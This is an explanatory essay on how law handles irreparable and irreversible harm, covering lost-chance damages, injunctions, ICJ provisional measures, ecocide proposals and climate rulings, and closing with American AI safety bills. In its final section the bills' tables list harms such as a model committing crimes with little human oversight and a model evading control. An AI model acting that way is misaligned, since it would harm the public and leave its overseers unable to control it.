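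The Washington Supreme Court allowed a claim in 1983 after a late diagnosis cut a man's chance of surviving from 39 to 25 percent. The Texas Supreme Court rejected this "loss of chance" doctrine in 1993, and Massachusetts adopted it in 2008. In England, the House of Lords rejected it for medical negligence by three votes to two in *Gregg v Scott* (2005), where a delay had reduced a cancer patient's chance of a cure from 42 to 25 percent.

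Judges who refuse these claims worry that the doctrine would displace the ordinary rule of proof. Anyone with a 30 percent case could call it a lost chance and ask for 30 percent of the damages, and hospitals and insurers would face many more claims. The House of Lords had raised a deeper objection in 1987, in the case of a boy who injured his hip in a fall. The hospital missed the injury for five days, and the trial judge found a 25 percent chance that prompt treatment would have prevented his disability. The Lords reasoned that the fall had either left enough blood vessels intact to save the joint or it had not, and that it probably had not. On this view, the boy never had a chance to lose, because the 25 percent measured only the doctors' ignorance of what the fall had done.

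That objection doesn't apply to the actress, because her success depended on a decision the organiser had not yet made. English courts still award damages for such lost chances, including the chance that another company would have agreed to a better contract. A population that permanently loses the power to replace its government is more like the actress than the boy, since the outcome would have depended on choices people had not yet made. But the doctrine only lets courts multiply the probability of an outcome by its value, and they would have no accepted way to value the governments people might have chosen.

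### When nothing equivalent exists

If a company destroys the last population of a rare orchid, money cannot restore it. Both the directive and the Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur protocol allow a substitute of a different kind, so the company might have to protect a large area of common meadow instead. The public would gain something, but people who valued the orchid because it was unlike anything else could reasonably say that they had received no remedy.

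Liability can still influence companies before damage occurs, because a company that expects to pay for option and existence value has a reason to take more care, even if its payment would repair nothing. This works only if the likely award is close to the real loss. An award of $120,000 would do little to deter a government that was prepared to send soldiers across a border.

Liability can also cover the cost of prevention, which is easier to price than a permanent loss. The directive requires companies to act against imminent environmental damage, usually at their own expense. In the Nicaragua case, the court awarded Costa Rica $185,414.56 for the dyke it had built to prevent irreparable harm to the wetland and for flights to check that the dyke worked.

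Under the preamble to the directive, liability requires an identifiable polluter, "concrete and quantifiable" damage and a causal link between the two. If a faction takes permanent power, the responsible party may be widely known, but the baseline would be impossible to establish without knowing how people would have voted for decades. The faction might also control the courts that would have to order it to pay.

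## Irreparable harm in court: orders made before the damage is done

Liability for environmental damage mostly settles who pays after a loss. A court can also order someone not to cause the loss. When an American court does this before trial, the order is called a preliminary injunction. If the judge waits for the trial, there may be nothing left to award. *Preliminary Injunctions on a Blank Slate* (Bray, 2026) gives the examples of a defendant who is about to sell a disputed pet, tear down a disputed house or export a disputed Vermeer.

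The judge has to decide before anyone has proved that the defendant did wrong, so the claimant must give a special reason for the order. The usual reason is irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later judgment, usually for money, could not remedy. Courts apply this reversibility test more often than any other, but whether a court could remedy the harm later is not quite the same as whether anyone can undo it.

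### The American test

The standard test comes from the Supreme Court's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc* (2008). A claimant must show four things:

- They are likely to win the case.
- They are likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order.
- The balance of hardships between the two sides favours them.
- The order would be in the public interest.

In that case, the Navy was using sonar off southern California to train sailors to find quiet submarines. Conservation groups said the noise injured whales and dolphins, and the Navy should first have written a full environmental impact statement. The Navy replied that it had trained there for 40 years without a documented sonar injury to a marine mammal. A trial judge let the exercises continue under six conditions, and the Navy challenged two of them. One required it to switch off the sonar whenever a marine mammal came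 within 2,200 yards, instead of 200, which made the protected area more than 100 times larger.

The lower courts had held that claimants with a strong case needed to show only a "possibility" of irreparable harm. The Supreme Court called this too lenient and required that the harm be likely. But it lifted the two conditions because it thought the need for realistic training plainly outweighed any irreparable harm from the sonar. A court can therefore refuse to stop an activity even if it accepts that the harm would be irreparable.

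Many judges used to weigh the conditions together instead of requiring each one. In 1986 Judge Richard Posner expressed this approach as a formula, under which a court grants the order if

P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

Here P is the probability that the claimant will win, Hp is the irreparable harm to the claimant if the court wrongly refuses the order, and Hd is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the court wrongly grants it. Suppose a claimant has a 40 percent chance of proving that she owns a house, and its demolition would cost her $500,000 that she could never recover. Delay would cost the developer $100,000. The two sides of the formula come to $200,000 and $60,000, so the judge should stop the demolition even though the claimant will probably lose. Under a strict reading of *Winter*, the judge would refuse the order, because a 40 percent chance of winning is not "likely". Some appeals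 courts have kept a looser requirement for the chance of winning, but they still require irreparable harm to be likely.

That requirement is a serious obstacle to claims about rare disasters. A 5 percent chance of destroying a city does not count as likely harm, however bad the result would be. By contrast, the International Law Commission's articles on prevention expressly cover a low probability of disastrous harm.

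### Injury to the environment

Environmental claimants have an advantage because judges readily accept that money cannot replace a forest or a species. In *Amoco Production Co. v. Gambell* (1987), the Supreme Court described environmental injury as "often permanent or at least of long duration", and said that if such an injury is sufficiently likely, the balance of harms will usually favour an order to prevent it.

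The claimants in that case, who included two Alaska Native villages, lost anyway. They wanted to stop oil exploration in the Bering Sea because officials had not followed a statute protecting the fish and wildlife that rural Alaskans live on. The appeals court had presumed irreparable damage because the government had not properly evaluated the effects. The Supreme Court rejected that presumption. Exploration itself was unlikely to harm the villagers' food supply, and the government could still refuse permission to produce oil. The companies, on the other hand, would have lost about $70 million that they had committed to that summer's drilling. (The justices also held that the statute did not apply so far offshore.)

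Claimants can still argue that the risk is itself a harm. In *Sierra Club v. Marsh*, a 1989 case about a cargo port in Maine, Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, held that this argument was still valid after the Alaskan ruling. He reasoned that officials add to the risk of damage when they decide without the information that the National Environmental Policy Act requires, and that they rarely reverse a project once it is under way. The argument failed in the sonar case, where the Navy had written a 293-page assessment. But the Supreme Court also noted that the Navy was not starting a new activity with completely unknown effects, which leaves the argument some force when a defendant is starting one.

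*Monsanto v. Geertson* (2010) concerned a permanent injunction, which a court grants after finding a violation of the law. The Agriculture Department had approved alfalfa engineered to survive the weedkiller Roundup without first writing an environmental impact statement. Growers of conventional alfalfa feared that bees would carry the gene into their crops. A trial judge cancelled the approval and banned almost all new planting of the engineered alfalfa nationwide until the statement was finished.

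The Supreme Court lifted the ban by seven votes to one, according to SCOTUSblog's *Monsanto Company v. Geertson Seed Farms*. The Court reasoned that the department might later choose a limited approval that kept the engineered crop far from the growers' fields, and that the growers could sue again if the department chose something worse. New planting was still unlawful in the meantime because nobody had appealed the cancellation itself. Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Determines No Presumption for Injunctive Relief in Environmental Cases* (2010) notes that the justices again stressed that injunctions are exceptional, even for environmental injuries.

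The chance to sue again is enough protection if the first mistake will be small and correctable. It protects less against something that reproduces or that people can copy, as in the spread model. For example, government scientists who searched roadsides in 2011 and 2012 found feral alfalfa carrying the engineered gene in three western states.

Congress can take the balancing away from judges. It did so in the Endangered Species Act, so the Supreme Court stopped the Tellico Dam without weighing the snail darter against the money already spent. In *The Incoherent Law of Environmental Injunctions*, Boudreaux (2025) argues for a similar rule across environmental law, under which proof of a continuing violation would normally lead to an injunction, with exceptions only for compelling national interests.

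### How often the rule decides a case

The modern test rests on an older rule that a court should order someone to act, or to stop acting, only if money would be an inadequate remedy. Laycock (1990), in *The Death of the Irreparable Injury Rule*, surveyed hundreds of cases and concluded that judges repeated this rule but did not follow it. He found that judges who wanted to grant a permanent injunction held that money was inadequate. As he wrote in a later book, "damages are never adequate unless the court wants them to be". When judges cited the rule and refused an injunction, he found that they had some other reason.

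Bray (2015), in *The Supreme Court and the New Equity*, points out that Laycock exempted preliminary injunctions from that argument. Laycock accepted that the rule does affect those decisions, partly because courts are reluctant to coerce a defendant who has not yet lost. The Supreme Court has revived the rule for permanent injunctions. In a 2006 patent case against eBay, it required claimants to prove both that their injury was irreparable and that remedies such as money were inadequate. Boudreaux objects that these used to be one requirement, and that the first now has no clear meaning. Some judges have read "irreparable" as "significant", although a small injury can be beyond repair.

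More recently, irreparable harm seems to have lost influence even over orders made before trial. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), a case about cross-state air pollution, the Supreme Court found that both sides had strong arguments about harm, so it decided on the legal merits. Vladeck's *92. How Ohio v. EPA Reshapes Equitable Relief* criticises the majority for dealing with the balance of harms so quickly. *The Regrettable Rebirth of Irreparable Harm to the Government* (Yaradi, 2026) finds that the court's 2025 rulings tended to assume that an injunction irreparably harms the government. If the government can always claim irreparable harm, a challenger's own irreparable harm no longer distinguishes the case from others.

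*The Purpose of the Preliminary Injunction* (Bray 2025) argues that judges should return to protecting the remedies they may need later. Bray's 2026 article gives them three main considerations: the downsides of acting, the downsides of not acting, and what the court is likely to learn as the case goes on. Brooks (2023) also argues that courts should count option value, because they will get to reconsider a preliminary decision. This is close to the economists' calculation about whether to build a dam now or wait for a survey. Judges rarely have figures for such a calculation, but it at least draws their attention to the difference between an order they can lift next year and a demolition that nobody can reverse.

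### Provisional measures between states

The International Court of Justice can make similar orders, called provisional measures, while a case between states is pending. The court must first find that it probably has jurisdiction. The state asking for measures must then show that the rights it claims are plausible and that the measures would protect them. There must also be an urgent risk of irreparable prejudice to those rights, meaning that the prejudice could occur before the final judgment.

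"Plausible" is an easier standard than the American "likely to win", and the court does not balance hardships as a separate step. Urgency is often the difficult part to prove. In 2006 the court refused Argentina's request to halt two pulp mills that Uruguay was building on a shared river. The mills would not open for about another year, and Uruguay was building them at its own risk, since it might lose the case.

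For decades it was unclear whether states had to obey these orders. The court's statute refers to measures that "ought to be taken", which reads more like advice than a command. On 2 March 1999 Germany sued the United States to save Walter LaGrand, a German citizen whom Arizona was due to execute the next day. Officials had not told him in time of his right to contact his consulate. On 3 March the court ordered the United States to take all measures at its disposal to keep him alive until it had decided the case, but Arizona executed him later that day. In its *LaGrand* judgment of 2001, the court held that provisional measures are binding, because otherwise a state could make the final judgment useless before the case was decided.

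*The Gambia v. Myanmar* shows what counts as irreparable prejudice. In November 2019 The Gambia accused Myanmar of breaking the Genocide Convention in its treatment of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. More than 700,000 Rohingya had fled to Bangladesh, and about 600,000 remained in Myanmar. On 23 January 2020 the judges unanimously ordered Myanmar to do everything in its power to prevent killings and other genocidal acts against those who remained, to preserve evidence, and to report regularly on the steps it had taken.

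The judges made the order without deciding whether genocide had taken place. They found it enough that the Rohingya had a plausible right to protection from genocide, were still extremely vulnerable, and would suffer harm that nobody could later repair if the fears were correct. Myanmar cited its efforts to bring refugees home and promote reconciliation, but the court did not think these removed the risk. The main hearings took place only in January 2026, six years after the order.

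### Three meanings of "irreparable"

Lawyers call harm "irreparable" when money cannot compensate for it, when nobody can physically undo it, or when it would make the final judgment pointless. These conditions often occur together, but not always.

| What happens before the judgment | Could money make up for it? | Could anyone physically undo it? | Would the final judgment still be useful? |
|---|---|---|---|
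| A neighbour cuts down trees that the claimant grew for timber | Yes | No | Yes, as an order to pay |
| A museum keeps a disputed family portrait safely in storage | No | Yes, by returning it | Yes |
| A company moves all its money beyond the court's reach | Yes, if it paid | Yes | No |
| A seller ships a disputed Vermeer to an unknown buyer abroad | No | Yes, if someone finds it | No |
| A state executes a prisoner | No | No | Not for the prisoner |

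The third column shows whether a harm is irreversible. The second and fourth show whether it is irreparable, which depends on what a court could still do for the claimant. The loss of the timber is therefore irreversible but not irreparable. The company's loss of money is irreparable in practice, even though a bank transfer could reverse it.

In the late 1990s, American investment funds claimed more than $80 million from a Mexican company that was close to insolvency and seemed to be moving assets out of its creditors' reach. The US Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that federal courts could not freeze the company's unrelated assets before judgment, mainly because English courts had not made such orders in 1789. English courts now make them regularly. In *Is Harm Ever Irreparable?*, the economist Sidak accepts that a defendant's inability to pay can make harm irreparable, but he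 argues that bankruptcy law and other mechanisms already address the problem. He is more sceptical of businesses that call their losses irreparable because nobody can measure them, since economists can usually make a reasonable estimate.

The $70 million at stake in the Bering Sea was also a purely financial loss, but the Supreme Court weighed it against possible damage to nature because it considered the loss unrecoverable.

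A court can find that harm may be irreparable and still value it in money later. In 2013 the International Court of Justice ordered Nicaragua to fill in a trench because of the risk of irreparable prejudice to Costa Rica's rights in the disputed wetland. Five years later, it valued the damage to the wetland in money.

### What a court needs before it can act

A court can make these orders only if someone is entitled to ask for them. The claimants in the sonar case had to rely on their own interests in watching, studying and photographing marine mammals. The Supreme Court therefore described their most serious possible injury as "harm to an unknown number of the marine mammals that they study and observe", which seemed minor compared with the safety of a fleet. If everyone shares a loss equally, there may be no one who can sue over it in an American federal court. By contrast, the International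 Court of Justice let The Gambia sue Myanmar, even though Myanmar's actions had not specially affected it. The court held that any party to the Genocide Convention could sue to enforce the duties that all parties owe each other.

The court also needs jurisdiction. The Gambia could sue only because the Genocide Convention lets its members take disputes to the International Court of Justice, and many treaties have no such clause. An American injunction normally binds only the defendant and those acting with the defendant, not a stranger who already has a copy of whatever the claimant wanted to contain.

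The harm must also be near. In the sonar case, the Supreme Court repeated that a judge should not issue a preliminary injunction merely to prevent "the possibility of some remote future injury". This makes gradual losses hard to challenge. An early claim may fail because the harm is still remote, and a later claim may come after much of the harm has already happened.

Finally, an order prevents harm only if the defendant obeys it. An American judge can fine or jail people who defy an injunction. The International Court of Justice has no police force, and any permanent member of the Security Council can veto enforcement. In March 2011 the court ordered Nicaragua and Costa Rica to keep their personnel out of the disputed wetland. Nicaragua dug two more channels there in 2013, and the court could do little except order it to stop and later rule that it had broken the first order.

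## Ecocide and climate rulings, 2021 to 2026

A court order can prevent permanent damage only if someone sues in time and the defendant obeys. Since 2021, lawyers and governments have tried two other ways to address such damage. Campaigners want to make it an international crime to risk severe and lasting harm to nature, and courts have set out what existing law requires of states whose emissions are changing the climate.

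### A proposed fifth international crime

The American biologist Arthur Galston used the word "ecocide" at a conference in 1970. Opinio Juris' *A Tale of Two Definitions* (2023) recounts that others had used his plant research to develop Agent Orange, a herbicide American forces sprayed in Vietnam, and that he campaigned to ban it. Fifty years later, the International Criminal Court could try people for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression, but the only offence in its statute that mentions environmental damage applies to wars between states.

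In late 2020 the Stop Ecocide Foundation, a campaign group, asked twelve lawyers to draft a crime of ecocide that would also apply in peacetime, and it published their text in *Commentary and Core Text* (2021). According to Voigt, one of the twelve, the aim was to start a debate about amending the International Criminal Court's statute.

The panel defined ecocide as "unlawful or wanton acts" by someone who knows of "a substantial likelihood" that they will cause "severe and either widespread or long-term damage to the environment". The damage does not have to happen. A factory manager who starts pumping poison towards a lake could be guilty even if the police shut off the pump before the lake is badly damaged.

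The panel's definition requires damage to be severe and either widespread or long-term. The wartime treaties had used similar adjectives, joined by "or" in one treaty and "and" in the other. The panel thought that "or" would cover damage that wasn't severe, and that "and" would exclude severe damage that lasted but did not spread. Under its definition, an army or company that permanently poisoned the only spring in a small valley could commit ecocide if the effect on the people or wildlife there was grave enough.

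The panel also dropped numerical thresholds. It thought several hundred square kilometres was too high a threshold for damage that harms thousands of people in one city, and that no figure suits a climatic system without clear boundaries. Damage can instead be "widespread" if it crosses a border or harms many people or an entire species, so wiping out a snail species that lives on only one hillside would count.

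Damage is "long-term" if it is "irreversible" or "cannot be redressed through natural recovery within a reasonable period of time". The panel considered one season too short and several decades possibly too long. It took the natural-recovery test almost word for word from the 2010 treaty on modified organisms. The test makes "irreversible" nearly redundant, because nature can't repair irreversible damage in a reasonable time either. It also covers much damage that people could repair. If engineers could restore a drained bog in five years but it would need two centuries to recover alone, the damage is long-term, even if the company responsible promises to restore the bog.

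The crime depends on what was likely when the accused acted, so a prosecutor would not have to wait to see whether the bog recovered. This avoids a problem in the review of NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, where a year was too short to judge the long-term effects. But judges would have to rely on ecological forecasts, which can be wrong, as they were for the snail darter.

### Vague words and a balancing test

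Critics soon objected that the definition left unclear where the crime begins. JURIST's *The Proposed Definition of “Ecocide”* (2021) argued that the drafters gave lawyers hardly any help with the complicated cases their text would produce. In *Ecocide Question*, Killean, Lentz and colleagues (2026) debated whether to add the crime to the statute, and its breadth and vagueness were still among the main questions.

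The panel's supporters can reply that the court already tries people for "other inhumane acts" and has given meaning to the word "widespread", and that judges would do the same for "reasonable period" over several cases. But the first defendants would not have that guidance. The court's statute also requires judges to read crimes narrowly and resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused. A judge unsure whether twenty years was a reasonable time for a forest to recover should therefore acquit, so the vague wording might on balance favour polluters.

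Opinio Juris raises two further objections: the definition lists no underlying crimes, and it punishes endangerment. The definitions of genocide and crimes against humanity list acts, such as killing and torture, which makes it clearer what is prohibited. A list would make this definition clearer too, though a closed one would miss methods that nobody had thought of. The objection to endangerment is weaker, because the existing war crime already covers launching an attack in the knowledge that it will cause excessive damage, whether or not the damage follows. There is also no point in waiting for a permanent loss to occur before punishing the conduct that risks it.

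The dispute over "wanton" is more basic. An act that is legal under both international law and the law of the country where it takes place can be ecocide only if it is wanton, meaning that the accused showed "reckless disregard" for damage that would be "clearly excessive" compared with the expected social and economic benefits. The lawyer Kevin Jon Heller argued in 2021 that this test made the crime about human interests after all, since enough profit or employment could excuse destroying an ecosystem.

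Vanuatu, the Pacific island state that later took up the definition, defended the balancing test in an annex to the Assembly of States Parties' *Report of the Working Group on Amendments* (2024). It pointed out that housing, transport, energy and food production can all do severe environmental damage, and that many such activities are the least destructive way available to meet essential needs. Without some balancing, the statute would criminalise people who build ordinary roads and power stations. That is a good reason to have a test, but not necessarily this one. The equivalent wartime test counts only a "concrete and direct" military advantage. The ecocide test has no such limit, so a mining company could cite jobs that might appear in fifteen years. Judges would also have no common unit for comparing those jobs with a lost species.

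The harm also doesn't have to be weighed against the benefits if the act is unlawful, and a breach of national law is enough. Suppose two companies each build a dam that floods the same kind of valley, for the same benefit, but one has an invalid permit. Only that company's directors could be guilty without any weighing of benefits. Vanuatu's commentary partly addresses this by suggesting that governments could allow a defence for people who took proper care and reasonably relied on a permit that a court later found defective.

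The court's usual rule on state of mind requires a person to be almost certain of the consequences. Vanuatu argued that hardly anyone is almost certain about environmental harm, and that "substantial likelihood" is closer to recklessness in national law. It read "wanton" as also covering a director who never asked what the damage would be. However, the prosecutor must separately prove that the accused knew severe damage was substantially likely, so a director who knew nothing of the danger should still be acquitted.

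### European offences

The European Union put irreversibility into binding criminal law before the International Criminal Court's members had voted on making ecocide a crime. Directive 2024/1203, adopted in April 2024, requires member states to create an aggravated offence for the worst environmental crimes, with a maximum prison sentence of at least eight years.

An intentional environmental crime is aggravated if it destroys an ecosystem of considerable size or environmental value, or a habitat in a protected site. The same applies if it causes "widespread and substantial damage which is either irreversible or long-lasting" to such an ecosystem or habitat, or to air, soil or water. Reversibility is also one of the factors in deciding whether damage is "substantial".

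According to the directive's preamble, these offences can include conduct "comparable to 'ecocide'". The Brussels Times' *Campaign for recognition of ecocide enters new phase at international court* calls this a sort of compromise, since the European Parliament had supported including ecocide and the European Commission's original proposal had left it out. Some cases still meet one of the two definitions but not the other.

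| Case | Panel's definition of ecocide | Aggravated offence in the EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Police stop a company dumping poison before any damage occurs | Yes, if severe damage was likely enough | No, though an ordinary offence may apply |
| An illegal oil discharge ruins 500 km of coast, which recovers in two years | Yes, because it is severe and widespread | Only if two years is "long-lasting" |
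| An illegal discharge permanently poisons one small spring outside any protected site | Yes, if the damage is severe | Probably not, because the damage is not widespread |
| A company clears an ancient forest under a valid permit | Only if the clearance is "wanton" | No, unless the permit is tainted by fraud, for example, or plainly breaks the law |

The directive is easier for prosecutors to use in one respect, because it does not require weighing benefits against harm. It can omit that test because the aggravated offence builds on conduct that is already illegal, and legislators presumably weighed the benefits when they decided what to permit.

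The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU and has more member states, opened its *Convention on the Protection of the Environment through Criminal Law* for signature on 3 December 2025. Like the EU directive, the convention includes a "particularly serious offence". The Brussels Times summarises this as intentionally causing irreversible, extensive and substantial damage to an ecosystem or protected habitat, or to air, soil or water. Both the convention and the directive require actual damage, and neither uses the term ecocide for the crime. The convention binds only the states that ratify it, while EU members had to put the directive into national law by 21 May 2026.

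Belgium's ecocide offence took effect on 1 September 2026, according to Stop Ecocide International's *Breaking News*, and two weeks later Croatia's government sent a similar proposal to parliament. Belgium's legislators went back to requiring that damage be serious, widespread and long-term all at once. They also limited the crime mostly to matters under federal control, which leaves out much of environmental law because Belgium's regions are responsible for it.

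### The amendment in The Hague

Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa formally proposed the panel's definition as an amendment to the Rome Statute in September 2024, and the Democratic Republic of Congo later supported the proposal. The International Criminal Court's member states had not adopted it when their annual assembly opened on 30 November 2026. The assembly runs until 7 December, according to the court's *Twenty-fifth session of the Assembly of States Parties* (2026).

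The proposal is before a working group that has recently focused mostly on the crime of aggression. In July 2025 the Assembly of States Parties gave aggression its own subgroup and planned a further meeting on it for 2027. Ecocide has no comparable timetable. A vote at the World Conservation Congress in October 2025 gave some indication of states' positions. Of the 46 states voting, more favoured recognising the crime than abstained, and campaigners named Oman, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Norway among the few opponents. Norway is the only one of those four that belongs to the court.

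Even if the amendment won the two-thirds majority it needs, it would take effect only for the states that accept it. The court could not try ecocide committed by nationals of a member state that had refused the amendment, or on that state's territory. A state with a large mining industry could decline to accept it. Governments can also be slow to ratify amendments they have adopted. In December 2017 the assembly added the use of biological weapons to the list of war crimes, and by November 2024 only 22 states had ratified the change.

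Meanwhile, the court's prosecutor has tried to do more with the crimes that already exist. The International Criminal Court's *Policy on Addressing Environmental Damage through the Rome Statute* (2025), which the prosecutor launched on 4 December, concerns the four existing crimes when people commit them by damaging the environment, or when they result in such damage. In *From Policy to Practice*, Sarliève and Martini (2026) call the policy groundbreaking and write that severe environmental harm "can now be prosecuted as an international crime". The quoted claim is too strong, because a prosecutor can't create a crime.

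A militia that burns a forest to drive out the people who live there might be committing a crime against humanity, and the policy tells investigators to examine the damage to the forest as well. If a company recklessly lets a waste dam collapse and destroys a river's ecosystem, there is usually no underlying crime to charge. The campaign group behind the ecocide proposal told The Brussels Times that the policy's most obvious gap is reckless harm in peacetime. The prosecutor also cannot charge a company, only its officers.

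A newer proposal would add "environmental destruction" to a planned treaty on crimes against humanity. Mehta (2026), in *Criminalising Catastrophe*, explains that the treaty would require states to prosecute these crimes in their own courts, so it would not depend on an international court that can take very few cases. But crimes against humanity must form part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, and most pollution is not part of any attack.

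### Germany: spending the future's freedom

Climate change fits criminal law poorly because the damage comes from billions of individually minor acts. The most important rulings have instead concerned the duties of states. In March 2021, three months before the panel published its definition, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on complaints against the country's 2019 climate act. Most of the successful complainants were young.

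The act required Germany to cut its emissions by 55 percent from their 1990 level by 2030 and set yearly limits through that year. It specified little for later years, except that the government would set further limits in 2025. The complainants argued that this was too weak to protect their lives and health. The judges rejected that argument because the legislature had wide discretion and people could still partly adapt to a warmer climate. They found for the complainants on a different ground.

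The court's reasoning began with Article 20a of the German constitution, which obliges the state to protect the natural foundations of life, including for future generations. The court read this as a duty to reach climate neutrality and to keep to the Paris Agreement's temperature limit. Because carbon dioxide stays in the air so long that its warming is practically irreversible, the limit implies a fixed budget of emissions for Germany. The government's expert advisers had put that budget at 6.7 billion tonnes from 2020. Under the act's schedule, less than 1 billion tonnes would remain after 2030, which would last under two years at the 2020 rate.

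Almost everything people do, including heating a home and travelling to work, still causes some emissions. Once the budget ran low, a later parliament would come under constitutional pressure to restrict those activities, perhaps drastically. The judges concluded that a law allowing high emissions now already affects the freedom people will have in the 2030s, and that parliament must justify this effect now, while it can still be changed. They described fundamental rights as "intertemporal guarantees of freedom".

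The court only ordered parliament to set out the path after 2030 by the end of 2022, so that people and companies would have time to develop alternatives. It did not find the 2030 target itself unconstitutional, because the carbon budget figure was too uncertain. Within months, parliament raised the 2030 target to 65 percent, added a target of 88 percent for 2040, and moved climate neutrality forward from 2050 to 2045.

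The ruling binds all German authorities but has only persuasive force elsewhere. No judge published a dissent. The court held that Germany must act even though it produces only about 2 percent of the world's emissions and cannot protect anyone's future alone. It reasoned that this made international cooperation necessary, and that other countries will hardly make cuts if Germany doesn't. The budget is harder to defend because it depends on contestable choices about Germany's fair share and how much carbon people will later be able to remove from the air.

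The argument is much weaker without the budget. In January 2022 the same court refused to hear complaints against several German states over their own climate laws, because federal law did not set a budget for each state. The rights in the 2021 case also belonged to living people who expected to be alive in the 2030s. The judges held that people not yet born have no individual rights to enforce, though Article 20a protects them in general terms.

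This ruling comes closer than any other major ruling to treating the loss of future choices as a legal injury in itself. The court needed to find that the constitution protected a freedom, that this freedom depended on a limited stock, and that the law let the present generation use up most of that stock. It did not need to predict a death, a flood or a financial loss.

### A ban that no state may contract out of

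The Inter-American Court of Human Rights gave irreversibility a much stronger role in Advisory Opinion 32/25, requested by Chile and Colombia and published on 3 July 2025. It held by four votes to three that international law contains a peremptory ban on human conduct that may irreversibly damage the balance of the common ecosystem on which life depends.

Peremptory rules, which lawyers call *jus cogens*, outrank all other rules of international law. Two governments can agree to set aside most rules between themselves, but a treaty that conflicts with a peremptory rule is void. The usual examples include the bans on genocide, slavery and torture.

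The majority relied mainly on what it called the principle of effectiveness. It reasoned that the existing peremptory rules protect people's lives and dignity, and that those protections would be worthless if the planet could no longer support life. It therefore concluded that the conditions for survival must have the same rank as the rights that depend on them. It supported this with scientific evidence that some damage to the planet's natural systems could not be undone.

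The three dissenting judges included the court's president, Nancy Hernández López. Their central objection was that a court can't make a rule peremptory by reasoning that the rule ought to exist. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a rule is peremptory only if the international community of states as a whole accepts and recognises it as one.

The dissenters have the stronger argument under current law. Probably no government would claim a right to destroy the biosphere, but governments can agree that such destruction is terrible without agreeing that no treaty may permit it. The ban is also hard to apply. The world's power stations might together irreversibly unbalance its ecosystem, though no single one will. The majority did not say at what point one state's share of the damage breaks the rule, so a government could accept the ban in full and keep approving power stations.

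The opinion does not bind states the way a judgment in a dispute does. But the court expects judges and officials in countries that have joined the American Convention on Human Rights to take its advisory opinions into account when they apply national law, and many Latin American courts do. The United States and Canada have not joined the convention.

### Significant harm and a stringent standard

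Less than three weeks later, the International Court of Justice issued its opinion, *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025). The opinion relies on treaties and the customary duty of prevention, and declares no new peremptory rule. The duty applies whenever there is a risk of "significant" harm, so a government can't defend itself by arguing that the damage might be reversible.

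The court found that emissions from all sources accumulate and together cause significant harm, and that having many sources does not prevent the duty from applying. It rejected several states' argument that the duty was made for cases like a smelter whose fumes cross one border, and could not work where every country contributes to the harm.

The court called the standard of due diligence "stringent" in this field and did not leave governments to decide for themselves how hard to try. The factors for judging a state's effort include the best available science, international rules and the state's own capabilities, so a rich country must do more than a poor one. States must assess the environmental impact of activities that pose a risk, and they should take a precautionary approach.

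The court applied the same reasoning to the Paris Agreement, under which each country writes its own climate plan. It held that governments have only limited discretion over what their plans contain, because the plans must together be capable of meeting the treaty's goals. It identified 1.5°C as the members' main temperature goal. A state that complies with the climate treaties has probably met its customary duties too, but a state outside them has to show that its policies meet those duties. This matters more since the United States left the Paris Agreement in January 2026.

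A government breaks the law if it fails to take appropriate action against emissions, and the court gave fossil fuel subsidies and exploration licences as possible examples. The government must then stop the breach and may owe reparation. Because these duties protect everyone's interest in the climate, any state can complain of a breach, even if the damage has not specially affected it. But a state that wants compensation must show a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between the wrongful conduct and its own loss. An island government might prove that the sea has ruined its wells but be unable to show how much of the damage came from another country's failure to regulate its coal industry.

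All fifteen judges voted for the opinion, though several added their own views. Judge Abdulqawi Yusuf criticised the court for describing the consequences in general terms instead of addressing the states that have done most of the damage. The opinion is advisory and not binding, but the customary duty it describes does bind states. Lawyers in national courts can cite the opinion as the most authoritative account of what that duty requires.

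## American AI laws: 50 deaths or a billion dollars, 2024 to 2026

American legislators who regulate the most powerful AI models have mostly defined catastrophic harm with numerical thresholds, whereas the climate rulings rest mostly on a duty to prevent "significant" harm, a word that judges can apply to new facts. The American definitions are based on a 2024 California bill, and later versions have changed the figures, the kinds of event that count and the duties that follow.

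### From mass casualties to 50 people

California's SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, defined "critical harm" to include mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The term also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from crimes that a model committed with little human oversight. A final clause added other grave harms of "comparable severity" to public safety and security. The bill did not define "mass casualties".

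SB 1047 would have based heavy duties on these vague words. Developers would have needed a way to shut their models down and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) quotes his explanation that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but should not settle for a solution not based on "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems.

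Wiener's next bill, SB 53, replaced "mass casualties" with a specific number of people, and replaced most of the earlier bill's duties with disclosure requirements. The July 2025 draft set the threshold at more than 100 people, and the version Newsom signed in September set it at more than 50. New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. The Kiowa County Press reported the bill's threshold as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damages. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after lawmakers agreed to amend it, and the 2026 amendment aligned its definition with California's. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026.

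The same month, the definition reached Congress in the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill for federal oversight of the most advanced models. Representative Lori Trahan has since proposed a revised version, which sets no binding federal safety standards, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Congress has passed neither version.

| Law or bill | People killed or seriously injured | Damage | Events that count |
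|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed September 2024) | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million | Weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; crimes by a model with limited oversight; other harms of comparable severity |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | 100 | At least $1 billion | Weapons; crimes by a model |
| SB 53, draft of July 2025 | More than 100 | Over $1 billion | Weapons; carrying out or assisting a cyberattack; serious crimes with limited human intervention; evading control |
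| SB 53, as enacted in September 2025 | More than 50 | Over $1 billion | Weapons; cyberattacks and certain crimes with no meaningful human oversight; evading control |
| RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | More than 50 | Over $1 billion | Largely as in SB 53 |
| Illinois SB 315 (July 2026) | More than 50 | Over $1 billion | Largely as in SB 53 |
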